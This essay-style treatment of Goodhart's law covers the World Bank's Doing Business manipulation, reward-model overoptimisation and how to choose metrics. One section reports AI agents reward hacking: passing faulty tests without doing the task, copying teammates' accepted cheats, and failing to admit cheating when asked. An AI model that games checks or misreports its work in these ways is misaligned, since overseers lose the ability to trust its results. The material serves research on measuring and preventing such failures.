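*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the CAST result well beyond patients who have had a heart attack, to other heart conditions for which the trial provided no direct evidence.

CAST was convincing because it assigned patients to treatment at random. Decades of records of untreated patients could have confirmed that those with fewer extra beats lived longer, without showing what would happen to someone who took a drug to reduce them. A failure is causal if the goal does not move, or moves the wrong way, when someone changes the metric for a randomly chosen group. The remedy is to find an action that does move the goal and to judge it by the goal, at least in a trial, before adopting it widely.

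### Adversarial: somebody else wants something else

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures according to where the other party's motive comes from. In *adversarial misalignment*, someone already has another aim and takes advantage of the regulator's metric. Their model has two equations:

regulator's metric = regulator's goal + X

agent's metric = agent's goal × X

X is whatever affects the regulator's score apart from merit. For example, a ministry might fund the applications with the highest marks, where marks reflect merit plus polish. A local official decides which applications to send on, and he sends polished ones from firms he favours and rough ones from firms he doesn't. The favoured firms may have no more merit than the rest, but they will get higher marks and most of the money without the official altering any marks.

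In a *cobra effect*, the regulator creates the motive by attaching a reward to the metric. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. The agent now pursues the metric as well as its original goal, and raises the metric in a way the regulator overlooked because nobody was using it before. A smaller reward helps here, but it would do little about the official, who already had his own motive.

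The World Bank's Doing Business index shows that the people who calculate a score can also manipulate it. The index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a business, with indicators for areas such as starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. Governments cared a great deal about their rank, and the Bank sold advice to some of them, including on the conditions these indicators measured.

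The World Bank paused the next edition of *Doing Business* after irregularities came to light internally in June 2020, according to the Bank's archive page. That December, the World Bank (2020) published corrections for four countries. It then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had changed the data and why. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

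They found that China's data was changed in October 2017, when the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. The finished draft ranked China 85th, down from 78th. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had the team calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data added, which would have lifted it to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. Her adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index, then worked with its managers to find figures they could change. A small group of team leaders changed China's figures for starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. The changes raised China's score by nearly a point and put it back at 78th.

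Djankov denied any role in revising the report, and Georgieva denied asking him to get involved, but Machen and colleagues found the staff's account more credible. They found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes. Georgieva later said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*.

Machen and colleagues found that Djankov told the team working on the 2020 edition to move Jordan off the top of the list of most improved countries. The team checked Jordan's data and found them correct, so it raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. It added a point for legal rights and lowered its estimate of the time firms needed to comply with a new sales tax. The change to the tax estimate also affected the United Arab Emirates, though not its rank. Djankov said the idea came from two officials responsible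 for the region, who denied suggesting it.

Djankov also had the team leave out reforms by Azerbaijan on three topics, which lowered the country's score by nearly two points and took it off the list. He suspected the government of influencing the private firms that supplied the data, and he told the investigators that his decision was correct. His suspicion may have been sincere, but the team had checked and confirmed most of the reforms. If a manager can adjust a country's figures because he believes somebody has gamed them, the country's rank depends on his opinion of it.

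Many of these edits were hard to recognise as manipulation one at a time. The team leaders who raised China's score looked for figures open to "reasonable question", such as a law that experts interpreted differently. The timing and direction of the edits were more revealing, because people made them after seeing the ranking, and every change to a country's figures moved its score the way somebody senior wanted.

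Machen and colleagues therefore recommended written rules for changing data, tighter control over late changes and regular outside audits. They also suggested keeping rankings inside the team until the report was final and releasing the underlying data to researchers afterwards. The World Bank (2021) instead dropped the index and promised a new approach to assessing the business climate.

### AI agents that cheat on tasks

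AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can also get a passing mark without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker that includes a test for this. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists the cheating rates over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

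Even the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, matters for an agent that works all day, because the agent would cheat about eight times in 1,000 similar opportunities. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%".

These figures depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also gave Opus 5.5 a low rate, but it was 11 per cent. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the next most honest model was at 39 per cent, and Grok was at 78. Comparing models on the same test is therefore more useful than looking at any single rate. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies, a milder version of the World Bank's conflict of interest. It pays for the public tests itself and publishes its results and its policy on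 conflicts.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. Asking the models was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and said it was wrong less than half the time.

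An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more when it works with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems. One test was faulty, so an honest solution could not pass it, and the instructions forbade cheating. When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

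Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A warning from an honest agent worked better than rejecting the cheats. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

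Cheating also carried over to new problems, at least within one conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes (39 against 32 per cent). In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on a second problem.

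The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test each time. Vaid notes, however, that another group found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models, so how the models rank may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore show how readily cheating can spread once it starts, but they don't measure how often it starts in ordinary use.

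One of Vaid's experiments suggests that the incentive caused the cheating. Among agents in teams with no examples to copy, 4 of 68 cheated when the instructions left out how the system accepts work. Among agents working alone without examples, 30 of 68 cheated when they were told in one added sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Working alone does not explain the higher rate, since 7 per cent of lone agents cheated without that sentence. The increase probably came from telling the agents what counted.

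This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra effect better than their adversarial misalignment. A model that has learned in training to pass checks can cheat without a hidden purpose of its own, and AISI uses the word "cheat" without implying an intent to deceive. Such a model needs better checks and different training, whereas a model with a lasting aim of its own might pass any check it recognised.

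### Does regression belong on the list?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional failure isn't what Goodhart meant. Goodhart wrote of a regularity that collapses, but the employer's regularity holds: one more point on the test predicts half a point more ability among top scorers, just as it does among average ones. The correlation is lower if the employer looks only at the top scorers, but this happens whenever people study a narrow range of scores.

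The objection seems right that regression should not be called a Goodhart effect. If the term means that the link between metric and goal weakens or reverses, then a link that was always imperfect and stays the same does not qualify. But regression still belongs on a checklist because people easily confuse it with the other failures. A manager who sees this year's best branch slip next year may conclude that its staff gamed the figures or became lazy, when they were only lucky the first time.

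*Some Comments* also suggests a narrower definition, which would count only failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes unavoidable. An evaluator can apply it by calculating how much regression to expect, subtracting it, and investigating what is left. If the employer's new recruit has an ability of about 1.8, regression alone explains the result, but if the top scorers hired over several years average 0.5, something else is wrong with the test.

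### Is "adversarial" one thing?

*Some Comments* also finds the adversarial category too broad to be very useful, and tentatively divides it by how the incentive goes wrong. Sometimes the wrong behaviour earns the highest score. Sometimes the right behaviour earns the highest score, but the incentives on the way there are bad. Suppose people pay 10 per cent tax on their whole income if it is 100,000 or less, and 15 per cent on their whole income if it is more. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 90,000, but someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 85,850, so a raise from the first salary to the second leaves them with less money. In other cases, the agent can falsify the report more easily than do the work.

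These failures need different repairs. The designer has to change what the score rewards in the first case and smooth out the threshold in the second. Neither change helps against false reports, where someone independent has to do the measuring. Doing Business mostly needed independent measurement, because a better formula for legal rights would not have stopped managers from changing the answers that went into it.

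In a comment on the objections, Manheim agrees that the adversarial form was less clear than the others and needed more work. He has since argued that every failure involving several parties is also one of the single-party failures, brought about by conflicting aims or poor coordination. On this view, "adversarial" describes who caused the failure, while the other three forms describe how the link between proxy and goal broke. The changes to China's data, for instance, were metric manipulation by people with another aim. A designer then has to ask both who caused a failure and how the link broke.

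### A rival scheme: structure, function and randomness

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, presents a different classification from the research group Convergence Analysis. It starts from a diagram of causes, with arrows from the action a regulator takes to the goal and from the goal to the measurement. A failure means that the regulator was wrong about some part of this diagram:

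- *Structure* is what affects what. Researchers developed drugs against the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, but the plaques may be only a symptom.
- *Function* is the size and shape of each effect. Doctors once advised parents to keep small children away from allergens, which turned out to do the opposite of what they wanted, because the immune system needs exposure to learn which foods are safe.
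- *Randomness* is how the unpredictable part varies. A planner who underestimates how severe the worst accidents can be will prepare badly for them.

The scheme also distinguishes three ways the regulator's belief can be wrong. It may have been false from the start, it may have become false before the regulator acted, or the regulator's own action may have made it false. Mateusz calls the last case a *non-interference failure*.

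Garrabrant's causal failures are errors of structure here, and his extremal failures are a kind of error of function. Adversarial failures are one way the world can differ between the time of learning and the time of action. Regressional failure occurs when the action affects the measurement directly as well as through the goal.

The scheme's most useful addition is to ask whether a proxy stopped working or never worked, a distinction Garrabrant's categories make less clearly. The Bank of England's equations for M3 fitted the 1960s well and failed after the rules for banks changed, so better statistics on the earlier years would not have prevented the failure. In CAST, the expectation was probably wrong from the beginning, and an earlier trial could have shown that.

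Mateusz also suggests an order of work. A designer would draw the arrows first, then estimate the effects, then consider the noise, since nobody can estimate the size of an effect before knowing that it exists. He treats noise that is simply added to the result as a mild problem because it does not change which action is best. That is true when the noise is the same for every option, but noise that differs between options can change the choice, as in the example of the applicants with one test and four tests.

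The scheme handles motives less well. If analysts treat a hostile official as just another change in the environment, their natural response is to update the diagram, and the official may then change his methods again. Anyone who classifies the problem as adversarial is more likely to consider rewards, audits and who does the measuring. The diagram therefore seems more useful for planning an action, and the four forms for explaining a bad result, because each form has a sign that can be checked in data.

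### Four questions to ask

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms often occur together, so finding one doesn't rule out the others. A company that promotes the salesperson with the best month may have picked someone who was lucky, had an unusually rich territory and invented some orders.

Measuring again is usually the easiest check, and it is best done first because some regression to the mean is nearly always present. Existing records may be enough to show whether the relationship between the metric and the goal changes at high scores, provided they include a measure of the goal. An experiment that randomly changes the metric takes more work, but observing who has high scores cannot replace it.

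To find out whether stakes matter, a designer needs a comparison measure that has none. Chicago had one in its state exam, which carried no consequences. Comparing scores before and after a reward begins is weaker evidence, because other things may change at the same time. Stakes can also produce the other failures, for example by pushing people's scores into a range that nobody has studied.

The lasting protection against adversarial failure is a *held-out measure*, a measure of the goal that is kept from whoever is optimising the metric. It also helps with the other forms, because all four questions are about the gap between the metric and the goal, which nobody can see without separate evidence about the goal.

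| Question | Answer that points to a form | What can mislead | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gap shrink when somebody measures the same cases again? | Yes: regressional | Lasting errors survive a retest with the same test | Discount high scores and average several measurements |
| Does the gap appear only at extreme scores? | Yes: extremal | Regression also makes the gap largest at the top, but without a bend | Cap the metric and stay within the range of the data |
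| Does randomly changing the metric move the goal? | No: causal | The method of changing it may have side effects of its own | Find an action that moves the goal and test it by the goal |
| Does the gap appear only when stakes are attached? | Yes: adversarial | Other things may have changed when the stakes began | Use independent measurement, written rules and weaker rewards |

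## How far a proxy can be pushed before the goal suffers

A designer who knows that a metric is imperfect still has to decide whether optimising it harder would help. In the employer's case, testing more applicants led to a better employee on average, but with a different kind of error in the test, it would have led to a worse one.

It helps to write the metric as

M = G + error

where the error is everything in the score that is not the goal, such as luck, a knack for tests or cheating. Under strong pressure, what matters most is how often very large errors occur.

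### Light and heavy tails

A distribution has a light *tail* if values quickly become rarer as they get more extreme, and a heavy one if they become rarer slowly. Height has a light tail, so if two strangers' heights add up to 4 metres, both are probably about 2 metres tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two strangers own £100 million between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

If the goal and a score's error both follow bell curves, a very high score usually comes from a good case with some luck. If the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, a very high score usually comes from one enormous error, and the case itself may be ordinary.

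*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy tail, in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. An exponential curve halves each time x increases by a fixed amount. A common example of a heavy tail is the power law, where doubling x always divides the chance by the same number.

### Four outcomes

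Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, represent optimisation pressure as a bar, m, that keeps rising. They ask what happens to the cases that score above it:

| Outcome | Correlation of M and G above the bar | Average goal above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
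| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), used "weak" for cases where more pressure on the proxy no longer helps the goal and "strong" for cases where it harms the goal. A case where the goal rises and then sinks back to the average is therefore strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one.

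For a goal and an error that both follow bell curves centred on zero, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, at a high bar,

average G above the bar ≈ m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is positive if better cases tend to get more generous errors. They assume that a is larger than b. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the goal rises by 4/5 = 0.8 for every point added to the bar.

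In this benign case, the goal G keeps improving as we select for higher scores on the proxy M. The average goal rises from 4.6 among cases scoring above 5 to 8.4 among those scoring above 10, even though the correlation between M and G falls from 0.89 over all cases to 0.54 in the first group and 0.38 in the second. The correlation falls because nearly all scores above a high bar are just over it, and the small differences between them hardly predict which case is best. A low correlation among top scorers is therefore no reason to stop raising the bar. The effort of finding higher scorers may be a reason, since about one case in 80 scores above 5 and only one in 260,000 scores above 10.

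### When heavy-tailed errors stop or reverse the gain

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked through several cases in which the goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The table shows three kinds of error for such a goal, all independent of it. The bell-curve error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the exponential error averages 0.1. The power-law error is always at least 0.1, and an error twice as large is eight times rarer.

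| Share of cases chosen | Average goal, bell-curve error | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The metric with the power-law error looks best beforehand. Its overall correlation with the goal is 0.96, against 0.94 for the other two, and it does at least as well as they do when selecting the top 10 per cent or more. With stricter selection, the goal falls back towards 0.5, the value a random choice would give. With the exponential error, the goal levels off at 0.90, because stricter selection then removes good and bad cases in equal proportion.

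For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest never selecting a share of cases smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. This minimum is about half of all cases for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 per cent for 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough. For the power-law error above, it sets the minimum at 30 per cent, although the goal keeps rising until about the top 8 per cent, and bell-curve errors need no limit. But it does show that a correlation of 0.9 gives little information about the single best score among thousands.

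### When the error depends on the goal

If the error is independent of the goal, even a very heavy tail only brings the goal back to its average. Dependence can do more damage, though not always. With bell curves, it only changes how much the goal rises, on average, per point of score. In the example with a = 4 and b = 1, a covariance of 1 lowers that gain from 0.8 to 0.71, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1. The order reverses if the designer selects the top 1 per cent instead of holding the score fixed, since the average goal is then 5.0 with a covariance of 1 and 4.6 with −1.

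The amount of noise can also depend on the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test is exact for anyone more than one standard deviation from the average. For everyone else it has errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 2. No error has a heavy tail, and the test favours nobody on average. Yet nearly everyone above a high bar is a middling applicant with a lucky score, because luck on that scale is far commoner than ability on that scale. The average ability above the bar never gets past 1. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because applicants near 1 need slightly less luck than the rest.)

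Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case of Goodhart's law by giving the largest errors to the worst cases. The goal cannot go below zero, and its average among cases whose proxy score exceeds a high bar m is about (s/m)ᵏ, where s is the smallest possible error and a larger k means the errors have a thinner tail. Doubling the bar divides this average by about four if k is 2 and by about eight if k is 3. A thinner tail is worse here because only a very bad case can then produce a very large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a goal with no lower limit, whose average above the bar falls without limit as the bar rises, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

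They also simulated a content recommendation system whose designers underestimate how habit-forming the content is. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the designers' metric had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. But the setting that scored highest on the metric produced less than 2 per cent of the highest satisfaction that any setting achieved.

### The curve for learned reward models

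Most measurements of how pushing a proxy affects the goal come from AI, where researchers can push the proxy as far as they like. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy, and what people actually prefer is the goal.

Asking people to judge answers is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these judgements to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized for the proxies' scores in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.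 *Reinforcement learning* changes the chatbot so that its answers score higher on the proxy.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original chatbot. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.) A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means an earlier fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Since d grows very slowly with n, this can take a long time. If the peak is at n = 100, the formula puts the return to the starting level at about n = 5 million.

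Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. With larger proxies and more training data, performance on the goal peaked higher and fell less afterwards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score, its measure of the goal, mostly to extremal failure, because optimizing against the proxy produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that two open reward models gave to random text and to 16,000 chatbot answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. Light-tailed errors that were independent of the goal would not have made the gold score fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, although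 OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails. Extremal failure and errors that depend on quality are compatible explanations, since strange answers could be both worse and harder to score.

Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original chatbot. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty gives no guarantee if the proxy's errors have heavy tails. A chatbot could then behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally give an answer with an enormous proxy score, which would raise its average proxy score a great deal while adding little to the penalty.

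### How common the fall is

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching paths, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one in different proportions, then gradually optimised each proxy harder. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the true reward ended below its peak. This figure depends on the worlds and proxies they chose, so it is not an estimate for real metrics, but it shows that pushing a proxy harder does not always harm the goal.

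There is a geometric explanation for why raising a proxy can help the goal at first and later harm it. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat sides, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy is reasonably good, this also raises the goal at first. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the goal, which is more likely the further the proxy's direction is from the goal's.

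Some errors in a proxy do no harm, however hard the proxy is optimized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four ways the goal can change as best-of-n and similar methods push the proxy harder: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They offer a proof that it changes direction at most once, whatever the goal, but this claim is too strong. Best-of-n mostly picks answers from around the top 1/n of scores, so a goal that is low in the top tenth, high in the top hundredth and low again in the top thousandth will change direction more than once as n grows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for one heavy-tailed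 error also showed a rise, a fall and another rise, although they were unsure how reliable these calculations were. Designers can reasonably expect a single peak, but they should check for others.

### What later measurements add

Newer experiments confirm the rise and fall on other tasks. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that the accuracy of best-of-n answers to school mathematics problems rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits training methods without a separate reward model.

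Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score best-of-n could reach grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41 per cent. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.

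Aouad and colleagues conclude that the safe amount of pressure, measured by the KL divergence, should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. With less pressure, the developer misses possible gains, and with more, the chatbot starts to exploit the proxy's errors. But their gold standard is itself a model, and they have not yet tested the rule with human judges.

Collecting new data during training also helps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of retraining the reward model and found less over-optimisation with each round, though the improvement began to level off after three. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly propose updating the proxy at intervals.

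### Whether averaging several proxies helps

A designer with several imperfect proxies can average them. If each of k proxies has an error variance of b, and any two errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average error is

b × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Averaging four tests with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the ability of the employer's winner from 1.77 to 2.24. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four tests raise it only to 1.97, and no number of tests can raise it above 2.05.

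Shared errors are likely in practice. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes, and if no component of a school rating measures music, the average won't reflect it either. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports combining models, but Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

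Heavy tails also limit what averaging can do. With the power-law error from the table, averaging four independent proxies makes an extreme error in the average 16 times rarer, but the tail keeps its shape, so the goal still falls eventually. The median protects better because one enormous error cannot move it far. If each of three independent proxies has a one in 1,000 chance of a huge error, the chance that the median has one is about three in a million. Majka and El-Mhamdi regard the best way to combine proxies as an open question.

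### What a practitioner cannot know in advance

The theorems' predictions depend on the shape of the error's tail, which practitioners rarely know. Finding it would require measuring the goal in the most extreme cases, which are rare and often missing from the data. A sample of 16,000 answers gives almost no information about an error that occurs once in a million. The metric's tail is easier to study and gives some indication of the error's tail, but Kwa and colleagues did not rule out rare, extreme errors that their search had missed. Most of the results also concern a threshold that rises without limit, so they do not show where the goal peaks.

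*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation on principle and leave a safety margin, because nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. This seems right. The paper also considers the strong case, in which pushing the proxy too far harms the goal, a plausible default for such systems. That is more of a judgement, because not knowing how heavy the tail is doesn't show that it is heavy, and the goal did not fall in most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. A safety margin makes most sense where the damage would be hard to undo.

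### Finding the stopping point

If the designer cannot calculate the peak, they have to look for it with a held-out measure. It can be slow and expensive, because it only has to cover a sample. A chatbot developer could ask people to judge a few hundred answers, and a school district could give a different exam to a few classes. (A guardrail metric can watch for side effects the designer already expects.)

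The designer then increases the pressure in stages and plots both the metric and the held-out measure at each stage. The pressure might be the number of candidates, the number of training steps or the size of a bonus. Doubling the number of candidates each time is better than adding a fixed amount, because the gains come slowly. The time to stop is when the held-out measure levels off or falls while the metric keeps rising. A widening gap between the curves is not enough reason to stop, since regressional failure widens it even while the goal improves.

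*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows what happens without such a rule. The researchers trained a model to answer legal questions and tested three early versions on 84 questions it had not trained on:

| Training step (of 476) | Proxy reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 42 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 37 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 28 |

The fall from 42 to 37 could be luck, since the standard error of each count is about 4.6 answers. The fall to 28 is harder to attribute to luck. Meanwhile, the proxy score improved steadily. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that the original had got right, and got only 4 right that the original had got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

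The designer should decide beforehand how large a fall in the held-out measure matters, and use enough cases to detect it. Choosing the best of many versions by the held-out measure also optimizes for that measure, so the chosen version's score will be partly luck. A second held-out set, used only once at the end, gives a less biased estimate.

Where regular checks are impossible, one careful calibration may be enough. Khalaf and colleagues score a sample of answers with both the proxy and a trusted measure, then calculate the n at which the goal peaks. Karwowski and colleagues use a rule that doesn't require measuring the goal. They stop training when a further change in behaviour brings too little extra proxy reward, given the largest plausible angle between proxy and goal. In their experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the goal, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent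 of the achievable reward, depending on the type and size of the simulated world.

When errors may be large, choosing a good option is safer than choosing the top scorer. In the earlier table, with the bell-curve error, a random pick from the top 10 per cent has an average goal value of 0.91, compared with 0.97 for a pick from the top 0.01 per cent. With the power-law error, the averages are 0.92 for the top 10 per cent and 0.61 for the top 0.01 per cent. Picking from the larger group therefore lowers the average goal value by 0.06 if the error has a light tail and raises it by 0.31 if the tail is heavy.

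Khalaf and colleagues use a softer version of best-of-n, which picks an answer at random but favours higher-scoring ones. In a test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 per cent of answers, this method did about 10 per cent better on the goal than always picking the top scorer, once there were about 50 candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of unusual answers, and accuracy kept improving as the number of candidates grew.

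The designer should also check a top score that is far ahead of the rest before anyone acts on it, because light-tailed errors seldom produce such a gap. If a trial can do no lasting harm, the designer should run it at more pressure than the real system will use. For example, a company that plans to pick the best of 16 answers can try picking the best of 1,000 on a few hundred questions and see whether the held-out measure is still rising well beyond 16.

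## Choosing the metric before the experiment starts

A held-out measure works only if somebody sets it aside before the optimising begins. Most other choices about a score are also easier to trust when made early, because once the results are in, people can see which formula favours which option. After seeing the ranking, World Bank staff looked for figures to change.

Much of the published experience with choosing metrics comes from online companies, which run thousands of *A/B tests* a year. In these tests, a randomly chosen group of users gets a new version of a product and another group gets the old one. The companies can check a metric against many past experiments. Schools and hospitals can rarely do this, but the order of the steps is the same for everyone.

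### What decision will the score support?

Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes two uses of an AI benchmark. A team uses a *compass* to guide its own work, so the benchmark only has to show which version is better. A *certificate* is used to show other people that a system is good enough to rely on, so the level of the score has to be meaningful. Programme evaluators have had terms for this distinction since 1967, when Michael Scriven separated formative evaluation, which helps improve a programme, from summative evaluation, which judges the result.

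A score can rank models well but be a poor guide to how accurate they are. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. The old benchmark was therefore still useful for picking the best model, even though it overstated how accurate that model would be on the new test set. Koyejo warns that the ranking can also become unreliable, for instance when some developers train towards a benchmark more than others.

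The two uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. A team that misreads a metric guiding its own work wastes some of its time, whereas a wrong certificate lets an unready system reach people who had no part in the measurement. A company can run a pilot before it commits, but a regulator often has to decide without one, and the companies it regulates will optimise for whatever threshold it sets.

A metric used as a compass, to choose between options, can be fast and cheap if its error is about the same for every option. To serve as a certificate that a system is good enough, a metric needs a threshold with a defensible meaning, independent measurement, and evidence from the setting where people will use the system. Koyejo thinks the real failure happens when someone takes a number produced for one use and applies it to the other. For example, a language school might reasonably use its own weekly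 tests to choose a teaching method, but then advertise the same scores to parents as proof of fluency.

### Write down the goal and what must not get worse

The designer should state the goal before naming any metric, because a number that an organisation already reports can easily replace the goal. For example, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had the long-term business goals of increasing its share of all searches and its revenue per search.

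*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a fault gave some Bing users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad. A company that used these two metrics to decide what to launch would have chosen the worse search engine.

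A growing share of searches over several years probably means that people like the search engine, but an experiment lasts only a few weeks, so users haven't had time to leave. Kohavi and colleagues compare the problem to a shop that raises its prices and makes more money until its customers go elsewhere.

They found the problem by splitting the total into its parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

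A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of the experiment fixes the number of users in each group, which leaves

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

Suppose users normally come 10 times a month and make 2 queries each time, for a total of 20. With worse results, they come 9.8 times and need 2.3 queries each time, for a total of 22.5. Total queries rise by 13 per cent, although people are coming back less often.

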